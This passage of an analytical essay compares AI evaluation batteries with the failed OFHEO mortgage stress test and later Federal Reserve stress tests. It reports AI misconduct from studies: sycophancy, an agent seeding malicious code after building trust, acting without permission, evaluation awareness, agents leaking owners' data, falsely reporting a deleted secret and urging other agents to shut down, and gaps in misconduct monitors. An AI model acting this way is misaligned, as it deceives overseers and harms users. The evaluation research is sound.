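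Outside researchers still find sycophancy in recent models. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models on personal and workplace conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy score, GPT 5.4 was in the middle and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the highest. Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* describes a Stanford study of documented weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Knowing about sycophancy and having tests for it has evidently not been enough to remove it.

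There is also no single agreed way to measure sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model abandons its answer when a user objects. Moving the instruction on answer format changed how often models gave way, and the paper concludes that such a detail can determine which model looks more sycophantic. The models still gave way at every strength of objection, so the paper treats the problem as real.

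A model's sycophancy can also depend on the product through which people use it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the same models in their chat interfaces and through the API, which developers use to connect their software to the models. One of its tests describes a quarrel from each party's point of view in turn, to see whether the model sides with whoever is asking. If answers differ between the chat interface and the API, as the title indicates, a good score through the API does not guarantee a good score in the chat product.

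Adding a test for a known failure makes that failure less likely to return unnoticed, provided that developers keep running the test on the product people use, but it does much less to catch new kinds of failure. OpenAI also promised some broader measures. It said that it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative, and that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These measures can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, though they rely on someone noticing the problem.

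### Back-testing a battery

A developer can measure how well its battery anticipates failures by running a back-test:

1. Freeze the battery at a chosen date, including its tasks, graders, pass marks and the rule for deciding on release.
2. List the failures that came to light after that date, from sources other than the battery, such as complaints and incident reports.
3. Run the frozen battery on each version that failed, and record whether the results would have stopped or delayed the release.
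4. Divide the number of failures flagged by the number listed. Then do the same for updates that caused no trouble, to find the rate of false alarms.

The false alarms matter because a battery that flagged every update would catch every failure and be useless.

The formal tests in OpenAI's battery, as it stood on 24 April 2025, did not flag the sycophancy failure. If a tester's doubt counts as a flag, the battery caught the failure, but the release rule did not let such doubts stop an update. Counting only this failure, the battery as OpenAI used it therefore scores zero out of one.

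Whether OpenAI should have given the testers' doubts more weight depends on how often they raised false alarms. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Their warning in April carried little information if they had doubts about every update, but if they doubted only this one, it was a valuable signal and OpenAI was wrong to overrule it.

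A single case cannot establish a detection rate. To estimate one, an evaluator would need dozens of failures from many releases. A battery that catches 95 per cent of failures still misses one in 20, and the April failure might have been one of those misses. The case is informative because OpenAI attributes the miss to the battery having no test for sycophancy.

If the battery were instead frozen in August 2025, after OpenAI had added its sycophancy test, it would probably flag the April version. OpenAI could confirm this by running the test on that version, but the GPT-5 card compares GPT-5 only with the most recent GPT-4o. Even a success would only show that the battery can recognise a failure OpenAI had already seen. To measure foresight, the list has to contain failures discovered after August 2025, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which a sycophancy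 test could not have predicted.

Someone who knows how a model failed can easily mistake an ambiguous old result for a warning. Developers could reduce this hindsight bias by recording their pass marks in advance and asking other people to compile the list of failures.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind

A back-test looks at failures that have already happened. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses past observations to estimate how often something new will turn up. Applied to failures, it takes the number of kinds seen exactly once and divides it by the total number of failures observed:

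chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

One way to see why this works is to remove one failure at random from a log of N failures. Its kind will be missing from the rest of the log only if that kind occurred once, which has probability N₁ / N. The estimate treats the next failure as if it were the one removed.

The same result follows from probabilities. If kind *i* makes up a share pᵢ of all failures, the chance that it is absent from a log of N − 1 failures and then occurs next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next failure is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N failures is N times that sum, so dividing that number by N gives the same chance.

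Here is an invented example. A shop has logged 40 failures of its chatbot:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Invents a refund policy | 14 |
| Gives a wrong delivery date | 9 |
| Misreads a receipt | 7 |
| Answers in the wrong language | 4 |
| Reveals another customer's order | 2 |
| Four other kinds, once each | 4 |

Four kinds occurred exactly once, so N₁ / N is 4/40, or 10 per cent. About one in ten of the shop's next failures should be of a kind it has never logged. If every kind among the 40 failures had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero. Unseen kinds might still exist, but they would probably be rare.

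The estimate depends on how the shop sorts its failures. If an engineer decides that two of the four single cases are the same fault, N₁ falls to 2 and the estimate halves to 5 per cent. Sorting is hard even within sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two language models acting as judges sorted responses into five types, including several forms of sycophancy. Each was right only about 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Their scores for how sycophantic each response was agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. A Good–Turing count requires identifying the form of sycophancy, which the judges did much less reliably than recognising sycophancy in general.

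A more serious difficulty is that the estimate assumes each failure is drawn independently from the same set of kinds, with the same probabilities. A new model changes those probabilities. A log kept before 24 April 2025 would have described the old GPT-4o. On the day before the update made a rare fault common, that log might have contained very few kinds of failure seen only once, and so implied a low chance of anything new. The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows a similar problem in mortgage lending.

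Logs are also incomplete. Users complain about a wrong delivery date, but many will not report an answer that flatters them, and some will give it a thumbs-up. The estimate counts kinds of failure regardless of how much damage each one does. It is most useful while the model stays fixed, for example during red-teaming before a release. Testers have good reason to keep looking if a large share of their latest findings are still one-off cases.

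### Searching for failures nobody has listed

Evaluators can also look for new failures directly, for example through automated auditing, in which a language model does the probing. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction about what to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools, adapting to what the tested model does over many turns. A judge model scores the finished conversation against a list of concerns. The auditor can reach situations that no one wrote out in advance, but the instructions and the judge's list still influence what it finds.

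UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with an internal version of a related tool, Inspect Petri. Other language models simulated the responses to all of Astra's tool calls, so UK AISI could see how an attack on outside targets developed, as well as whether one took place. A fixed list of questions would have missed most of the behaviour this revealed. According to OpenAI's card, Astra sometimes made legitimate contributions to a simulated project to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. It often asked the user for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent), which in some cases it had recognised as automated.

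But because the scenario came from known attacks, the result is good evidence that automated tools can explore a known danger in depth, and much weaker evidence that they can discover an unknown one. UK AISI warns that its tests covered a narrow range of undesired behaviour and may miss many other kinds. Its separate tests found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Testing models that recognise tests may also get harder. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

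A second approach is to search transcripts of the model at work. OpenAI ran a deployment simulation for GPT-5.5, as it later did for Astra. Analysts then grouped the flagged cases by the user's situation and what the model had done. The groups covered 86.4 per cent of the flags, and the remaining cases might include an unfamiliar failure. Behaviours that had become more common included treating existing work as the model's own and taking action when the user had only asked a question.

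OpenAI also ran an experiment close to a back-test for unnamed failures. Its monitoring model uses written descriptions of known kinds of misconduct, plus a catch-all category for anything else. Researchers took cases of a known kind, removed the description of that kind from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again to see whether it would still flag conduct its instructions no longer described.

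Without the descriptions, the monitor still rated 95 per cent of severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it underestimated their seriousness, rating fewer than half at 3. With the descriptions, it had rated real severity 3 transcripts correctly 97.6 per cent of the time, on a set of 21. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so more than half of the serious failures of a kind not described to the monitor would have been rated below the level they usually read.

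OpenAI is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings, because people cannot read everything. In Astra's deployment simulation, about 7,400 tasks received a flag at severity 1 or 2. The experiment may also overstate the monitor's ability, since OpenAI had already discovered the hidden kinds of failure and the monitoring model may have encountered them in its training. A failure unlike anything in that training could be harder to recognise.

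Still, the experiment suggests that a battery can catch problems its designers have not named. A monitor with a general concept of misconduct flagged nearly all the serious cases without a description of them. Similarly, the expert testers in April 2025 sensed a problem that was not on their list. A broad behavioural test run on ordinary conversations can work the same way.

The April 2025 A/B test was also broad, but its result was misleading because it measured whether users were pleased. A more useful broad test would give the old and new versions the same thousand ordinary prompts and ask reviewers to describe every consistent difference, without giving them a list of faults to look for. Reviewers would probably have noticed that the new GPT-4o agreed with people more often. They would still have had to decide whether that was an improvement, and OpenAI would have had to give their judgment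 more weight than the users' approval.

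## The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002–2008

Economists were able to back-test one failed stress test in detail because the regulator had published its equations. The test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US companies that buy mortgages from lenders, keep some, and bundle others into securities. They guarantee that investors in these securities will be paid even if borrowers default. In June 2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans.

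From 2002 to 2008 the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, tested every quarter whether each company had enough capital to survive ten bad years. Both passed all 24 times. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them, and the US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, reran the test to find out why it had given no warning (*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, 2015). They covered only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75 per cent of the companies' business and caused most of their losses. They did not have the companies' own loan records, so they used a commercial dataset with similar averages.

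### How the test worked

Congress ordered the test in 1992 and specified much of its content. OFHEO had to check whether each company's capital would stay above zero through ten years of heavy credit losses and extreme interest rates, and then add 30 per cent to the capital required to cover management and operational risk.

The law required OFHEO to base credit losses on the worst historical losses from loans made over two or more consecutive years in neighbouring states that together held at least 5 per cent of the US population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. For house prices, it used the path of prices in one region, West South Central, from 1984 to 1993. A scenario like this is easy to defend because it has already happened somewhere, but its severity depends on how bad the worst regional episode was.

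OFHEO then had to predict how many borrowers would default along that path. In any quarter a borrower may default, pay the loan off early or carry on paying. OFHEO's model gave each group of similar mortgages a default score *d* and an early-repayment score *p*. Each score was a sum of coefficients for characteristics such as the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. The chance of default in that quarter was:

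eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ + eᵖ)

OFHEO estimated the model's coefficients from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them while the test was in force. For default, the coefficient was 0.233 for loans above 90 per cent of the house's value and −1.150 for loans of 60 per cent or less. The difference is 1.383, and e to the power of 1.383 is about 4. In the model, a borrower with a very small deposit was therefore about four times as likely to default as one with a large deposit, other things being equal.

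For each default, OFHEO counted the discount on a foreclosed house, the cost of foreclosing and selling, and the interest the company still owed investors. It set these losses against the fees the company earned for its guarantees. OFHEO did the calculation twice, once with interest rates rising and once with them falling, and based the capital requirement on the worse result.

Whatever the test showed, a simpler rule also required each company to hold capital of at least 2.5 per cent of the assets on its balance sheet plus 0.45 per cent of the loans it guaranteed. For a guaranteed mortgage of $200,000, that meant at least $900 of capital.

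### Why the companies passed

Observers called the test "state of the art" when it came into force. In a paper for Fannie Mae's own series, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists wrote that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

The test was the weaker of the two requirements. Freddie Mac's stress-test requirement stayed below 2 per cent of assets from 2003 to 2007, while the simple minimum ranged from 3 to 4.5 per cent. The companies also passed on the basis of the capital they reported. In 2005 OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts. The corrected figures showed that its capital was below the simple minimum in 2002 and 2003, and almost exactly at the stress-test requirement in 2003.

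The test gave the wrong result even though OFHEO had designed it to measure the hazard of falling house prices and mortgage defaults. Unlike sycophancy for OpenAI's battery, this risk was not novel.

### Separating the causes

Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's default model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so any remaining error had to come from the model rather than the scenario. The model predicted that about 0.5 per cent of the mortgages would default over two years. The actual figure was about 2 per cent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 per cent in 2008, four to five times the forecast.

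They then re-estimated the same model every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data. This roughly halved the forecast errors after 2006, because the relationship between debt and default had changed. By the end of 2008, the updated coefficients implied that a borrower with a very small deposit was 16 times as likely to default as one with a large deposit, compared with four times in the older data.

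The forecasts improved further when the model also included local unemployment, county house prices, credit scores and whether income documents were missing. Unemployment and county prices helped most, while credit scores and missing documents made no significant difference. Credit scores and loan sizes in the data had worsened only modestly during the boom, so careless lending does not explain most of the model's error.

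The scenario was also too mild. In OFHEO's scenario, house prices rose by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters and then fell 11 per cent from peak to trough. In the actual crash, they fell almost 18 per cent. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, and for much of that time the scenario did not expose new loans to falling prices.

Frame and colleagues combined these changes to see when the test would have shown losses above the 45-basis-point minimum:

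| Default model | House prices in the scenario | When losses pass 45 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's path | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | OFHEO's path | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | OFHEO's path | Near the end of 2007 |
| OFHEO's original | Actual path after 2006 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Actual path after 2006 | By the end of 2006 |

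OFHEO's original model would have produced its warning in the quarter the companies failed. The updated model with added variables would have produced it up to a year earlier. With the actual price path, that same model would have produced it almost two years before the rescue. At the time of the rescue, using OFHEO's own price path, the original model estimated losses of 51 basis points, the re-estimated model 170, and the model with added variables about 370, or $7,400 on the $200,000 mortgage.

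OFHEO could have re-estimated the model from data that existed at the time. But nobody in 2006 could have known the path that prices would take, so the last two rows use hindsight. The national fall in prices was the largest since house price indices began, and the credit rating agencies did not expect it either.

The scenario was milder than what happened. Frame and colleagues consider this part of the explanation for the failure, but "not … an indictment of the test itself". A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail, but the capital needed to pass it might cost more than the added stability was worth. However, they think it fair to criticise the assumption that prices would rise for the first ten quarters.

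### Loans the companies had not yet made

Even the improved test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, a result that Frame and colleagues found hard to believe.

This is because the test covered only the loans a company already had on the day of the test. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Under the model with added variables, the expected loss in the third quarter of 2008 was 5.6 per cent of the original balance for loans from 2006 and 2007, compared with 0.3 per cent for loans from 2003.

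A serious argument for leaving future loans out was that OFHEO would have had to estimate how many loans the companies would make, of what kind and to whom. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised against including future loans because the estimates would be speculative and would complicate an already complex model.

AI evaluation has a similar gap, because customers build many products on a model only after its release. OpenAI partly filled this gap for Astra when it tested the always-on agents. OFHEO also tested the new loans once they were on the books, but by then it was too late to prevent them.

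An earlier warning might also have caused problems. To raise their capital quickly, the companies would have had to lend less, charge more or sell many new shares. Frame and colleagues warn that this would have made mortgages harder to get and might have worsened the crisis. The test assessed each company separately, so it could not show how the companies' responses might worsen the crisis.

### Why OFHEO never updated the model

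The 1992 law required OFHEO to seek public comment on the test, publish it, and describe it precisely enough for anyone with the data to apply it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model could not be a "black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements. OFHEO published every equation and coefficient. Frame and colleagues think this discouraged OFHEO from changing the test by making changes cumbersome, and that the test became a compliance exercise.

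OFHEO was also politically weak. It depended on Congress for its budget every year, while the companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget made the money conditional on replacing its director. These pressures make it hard to say how much of the inertia came from disclosure alone, since a stronger agency might have published its model and still updated it.

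### US bank stress tests since 2009

US regulators began their next stress test in February 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, and it covered the 19 largest banking organisations. According to Greg Feldberg, a Yale researcher then at the Federal Reserve, a handful of banks had to raise capital, and publishing the results eased investors' worst fears.

Judge, in her paper for Microsoft, attributes much of this success to the circumstances. Regulators could base the scenario on hardship the economy was already facing. Congress had also given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and could not raise money elsewhere. Without such funds, regulators are reluctant to publish bad news about a bank, because the news itself can do damage. The 2009 test is therefore weak evidence that stress tests can predict a crisis, though it is good evidence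 that a rigorous test can restore confidence.

Annual tests followed from 2011. Their scenarios are now much harsher than OFHEO's. The 2026 test assumes a 30 per cent fall in house prices, nearly three times the fall OFHEO assumed. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Lisa Cook (2026), a governor of the Federal Reserve, credits the tests with making large banks more resilient, though she is assessing her own institution's work.

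Critics still find the tests too predictable. In a 2017 working paper from the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, researchers compared banks' loan losses under the "adverse" and "severely adverse" scenarios used from 2015 to 2017. According to the Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, they found a "nearly perfect linear relationship" between the two. If every bank's losses in the harsher scenario were about one and a half times its losses in the milder one, running the second scenario would reveal almost nothing new. The three to five scenarios that Schuermann recommends would help only if they differed enough in kind to hurt different banks.

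Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used only the harsher scenario for the main test. The same reforms excused most banks from running their own versions, and only the eight largest and most connected must still do so every year. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the regulator's model and stop developing their own. That would be a form of portfolio risk, because banks that use the same model would overlook the same dangers.

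The events of March 2020 came close to an accidental back-test of the Federal Reserve's stress-test models, because its 2020 test included a shock to financial markets that resembled the real one that month. *The Fed’s stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change* compared the projected losses with what happened and concluded that the models were inaccurate. Its two writers were advocates for the banking industry, which wants access to the models and often objects to the capital they require. Their comparison is still useful, but it covers a single shock. Governments and central banks also intervened heavily that spring, which may explain part of any gap between projected and actual losses.

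A better stress test might not have helped Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was not in the Federal Reserve's stress test, and the test had no scenario of rising rates. Feldberg reports an argument by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, that testing the bank against higher rates would not necessarily have led to a higher capital requirement. Higher rates would also have increased the bank's projected interest income, Covas argues, offsetting part of the loss on its bonds. Feldberg notes that Covas has an interest in the matter but thinks he has a point.

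Feldberg thinks a different measure would have worked better. The Basel Committee's standard for interest-rate risk measures how much a rise in rates would reduce the economic value of a bank's equity, roughly the value of its assets minus its debts. A bank is an outlier if the loss exceeds 15 per cent of its highest-quality, or tier 1, capital. By Silicon Valley Bank's own figures, a rise of 2 percentage points would have reduced its economic value by 22 per cent in 2020 and 35 per cent in 2021. These are percentages of economic value, not tier 1 capital, so the comparison is rough, but Feldberg has no doubt that the bank would have breached the standard. US regulators had helped develop the standard but never adopted it.

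### The dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's models

For years the Federal Reserve described its stress test models without publishing them in full. In October 2025 it proposed seeking comment on its models and scenarios every year and released the models' equations, variables and coefficients, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. OFHEO had already published the same information about its stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

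Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that the old process had "limited transparency", swung widely from year to year, and gave banks no meaningful way to appeal (Volkova, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). She also said that the Federal Reserve had promised more transparency to avoid a lawsuit (regreport.info, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment*, 2025). Capital requirements cost banks money, so banks reasonably want to know how the regulator calculates them. Outside scrutiny may also improve the models, which the two industry advocates hoped for after 2020.

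Michael Barr, a governor who had previously held Bowman's post, voted against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and make their balance sheets look safer at the time of the test. If many banks choose the same assets, the test could create the shared exposure it ought to detect. The Federal Reserve cannot take back a model once it has published it. Barr also expects banks to object to any part of a model that raises their requirements and stay silent about parts that are too lenient, so that comments gradually weaken the test.

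Barr also objected to the new models themselves. He says three of them would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about 1 percentage point, or some $115 billion. The Federal Reserve said changes to a fourth model, which forecasts banks' income, would largely offset this increase. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the model relies on the banks' own estimates, which they have a reason to make optimistic.

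Even supporters of disclosure concede some of this. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, notes that Randal Quarles, who then held Bowman's post, acknowledged "some risk" in 2018 that firms would exploit greater transparency. Feldberg wants regulators to publish enough to help banks manage their risks but not enough to make the test easy to game, and he cites OFHEO as a warning.

The OFHEO case supports Barr's fear of outdated models better than his fear of gaming. Frame and colleagues say that publication would have allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to take risks the model captured poorly, but they do not measure whether the companies did. The case is also an argument for disclosure, since outsiders could later identify the model's faults only because OFHEO had published it, although publication did not get those faults corrected in time.

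The Federal Reserve's board approved the final rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Federal Reserve's record of the vote lists Barr as the only opponent again. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) explains that the Federal Reserve will now seek comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models, and will average the results of two years' tests. Averaging begins in 2028. *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian news site TNOnline, adds that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the more damaging one will count. The added shock meets a small part of the demand for more scenarios.

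An annual review could keep the models more current than OFHEO's, which had no regular revision. But the first round of comments has already delayed the next update of banks' capital requirements until 2027. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation he had predicted. One delay during a change of system does not prove him right. Better evidence would be whether the models change when banks' business does, and whether banks shift towards assets on which the models project low losses.

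### Known tests in banking and AI

AI developers can also game a test they know by training a model on its tasks, or on very similar ones, so that its score rises without a matching change in its behaviour elsewhere. This can happen without intent to cheat, because published tasks end up in training data. Astra's perfect score on known flaws in Chrome, and its much lower score on flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, may be an example.

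The usual remedy is to keep some tasks secret, as the Federal Reserve used to do with the details of its models. But banks do not write the Federal Reserve's scenarios, whereas an AI developer writes much of its own battery, chooses the pass marks and decides what to publish. Secret tasks protect a test from gaming only if the people who train the model cannot see them. Outside testers can keep the tasks from those people, but a tester whom the developer selects and pays has a reason not to displease it. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for their ratings.

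An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, even if nobody at the company has tried to game it. Keeping the tasks secret would not solve this, because a model can detect a test it has never seen before. Mortgages do not pose this difficulty. A bank's managers may tidy its balance sheet for a stress test, but its borrowers do not become more reliable because a regulator is running a calculation.

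OFHEO's coefficients were perfectly repeatable, but they became steadily worse at predicting defaults as borrowers' behaviour changed. An AI developer can run both a fixed set of tasks for comparison and a regularly renewed set for relevance, and report the two separately.

AI developers could build a record of back-tests much faster than bank regulators can, if they kept their old batteries and published the results. Large housing crashes are rare, so Frame and colleagues could judge OFHEO's test against only one crisis. Developers release several models a year, and faults emerge within days or months.

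### Losses in money and scores without a common unit

OFHEO could combine very different problems in one calculation because it could measure them all in dollars. A default in Oklahoma, a fall in interest rates and the legal costs of a foreclosure all reduce a company's capital, so OFHEO could subtract the losses from that capital and see whether any remained.

Evaluators cannot add up the results of an evaluation battery in this way. Astra's results include how often it looked for a way round a barrier, what share of Chrome flaws it could exploit and how likely a prompt injection was to succeed. All three are percentages, but their sum or average would be meaningless. Evaluators also cannot easily decide whether a fall in one makes up for a rise in another.

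For a narrow deployment, evaluators could convert the scores into money by multiplying the number of times each situation arises by the chance of failure and the cost of each failure, then adding up the results. Suppose the refund chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and invents a policy in 1.2 per cent of its answers, at a cost of $40 each time. Those errors cost $4,800 a day. If it also reveals another customer's order in 0.05 per cent of its answers, at a cost of $500 each time, that adds $2,500. The shop can compare the daily total of $7,300 with what it saves each day by using the chatbot.

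This describes an average day, whereas OFHEO asked about a terrible decade. To ask a similar question, the shop would assume that one fault affects every conversation at once and estimate how much it would lose before someone noticed and switched the chatbot off. For that, it would need to know how quickly it could respond, which no test of the model can show.

The calculation does not work for a general-purpose model, because the developer has only a rough idea of how often each situation will arise, and there is no accepted monetary value for the harm from a reply that encourages self-harm or advice that helps someone make a pathogen. Choosing a value would hide a moral judgement. It may be more honest to keep separate limits for separate harms, as OpenAI does with its levels for biology and cybersecurity, even though such limits cannot show whether the total risk is acceptable.

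AI also has no close equivalent of capital, which can absorb a loss whatever its cause. Safeguards such as filters and monitors make particular harms less likely, but they cannot absorb a harm nobody foresaw. Insurance or a compensation fund could repay wrongful refunds but could not undo an injury. However, a developer can hold back a model that fails before release, while a regulator that finds a weak bank has to deal with one that already holds other people's money.

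OFHEO's test expressed losses and capital in a common unit and compared them with basis-point precision. Its loss estimates were still wrong because the coefficients were out of date, the scenario was mild and the worst loans did not yet exist.

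## Experiments that test groups of AI agents

A developer that tests a model without other agents has to assume that the results will still hold when the model works with them. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to that assumption. One observed live agents while people tried to break them, and the other gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

### Two weeks with six live agents

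In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers interact with six AI agents over two weeks, often as attackers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and messaging. Each agent had its own isolated cloud machine with unrestricted command-line access, and could rewrite its own instructions. The agents used email and Discord, a messaging platform, to talk to their owners, strangers and one another. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as their language model and shared one Discord server. The other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

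The paper describes 11 main cases. Agents carried out commands for strangers, disclosed an owner's bank and medical details, and accepted an impostor as their owner. Some filled their owner's storage or started background processes that would never end. One agent disabled its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret, then reported that the secret was gone when it was still in the mailbox. False reports like this are especially concerning in a group because another agent may act on them.

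### How many failures needed a second agent

Shapira and colleagues argue that when agents interact, individual failures compound and new kinds of failure appear. Their 11 cases give this claim limited support. In eight, one agent dealing with people was enough to produce the failure. A ninth was a success, in which one agent taught another to download research papers and the two worked out why the first method failed on the second machine.

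In the remaining two cases, a second agent made a difference, but one agent did part of each alone. In the first, an agent set up endless background processes by itself, but a conversation that lasted at least nine days required two agents. In the second, an agent acting alone adopted a set of rules that an outsider could rewrite. It then passed the rules to another agent without being asked and, influenced by the rules, tried to get other agents to shut down.

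A researcher had told both agents to answer each other's messages with a follow-up question, which makes the nine-day conversation less alarming. They used about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or perhaps 45,000 words. More surprisingly, they also took on a project nobody had given them and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other.

The researchers had planned this test after a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one of them down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Attributing a failure to interaction between agents therefore requires a full log of who wrote each message.

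In one episode within the looping case, an agent in a shared channel mistook its own earlier messages for those of a copy of itself and began posting its source code so that the two could compare code. This confusion, which lasted about six minutes, has no obvious equivalent for an agent working alone. It depended more on the shared channel than on the second agent, but a test without such a channel would not have revealed it.

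Interaction also made some agents safer. The paper lists five further cases in which the agents resisted what the researchers were attempting. In one, a researcher made the same questionable request to both Opus agents. One refused and the other complied, although they ran on the same model. When they later read each other's summaries of the day, the first warned the second, and they agreed to be more cautious. In another case, the same two agents correctly rejected a message claiming that an impostor controlled their owner's account. But they checked the claim by asking that same account, and then each treated the other's agreement as further evidence. If the message had been true, they would have reinforced each other's mistake.

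Eight out of 11 is a count of the cases the paper presents, not a rate. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how often failures occur. People started most of the agents' actions, so the agents had few chances to affect one another. The low number of cases that involved interaction is therefore weak evidence that interaction is harmless. The count mainly shows that a careful test of one agent, with real tools, memory and hostile strangers, could have found most of these problems.

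### The same model alone and in a team

Isolating the effect of the group requires keeping the model and the task the same and changing only the number of agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in three settings in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of them work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models. They define an AI organisation as a set of agents that have different roles, communicate and share a goal.

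In the first setting, an AI consultancy answers ten requests for business proposals. Each request is based on conduct that a US federal agency acted against, so the requests are historical scenarios in the sense used for banks. One request comes from a bank that wants higher lending profits and points out that its most profitable customers include poor and minority households. In the team version, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchange emails until a communication director writes the proposal. In the single version, one agent receives the same request and a list of the roles, and simulates the discussion before writing the proposal.

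Seven language models then grade each proposal for business value and ethics. The ethics grade measures only how well the proposal fits a rubric based on Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

The other two settings involve software and need no judge, because the finished program runs on new data. A project manager divides the work among coding agents that approve each other's code. One task is to build a news recommender that picks 50 articles to attract as many views as possible. The researchers gave false articles higher expected views, and they measure harm as the share of misinformation recommended. The other is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as a discharge, and harm is the share of sepsis cases missed.

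The researchers ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than lone agents on business goals and lower on ethics in all three settings. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the differences in ethics scores, which range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column is the sum of the paper's regression estimates.

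| Setting | Team minus lone agent, Opus 4.1 | Team minus lone agent, Opus 4.5 | Lone agent's gain from the newer model | Team's gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 | +0.504 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 | +0.213 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 | +0.171 |

The last two columns matter most for a developer who tests only lone agents. In the news task, the lone agent and the team improved by exactly the same amount, so the team stayed just as far behind. In the consultancy, lone agents scored almost the same with both models, while the teams improved by half the scale. Lone agents already scored well there and had less room to improve, but a developer who saw only their scores would still have learned very little about how the teams had changed.

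### How far the result extends

Part of the consultancy gap comes from refusals. Lone agents more often declined to write a proposal, or wrote a different one, and the graders gave refusals very high ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap for Opus 4.1 fell by less than a quarter, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale.

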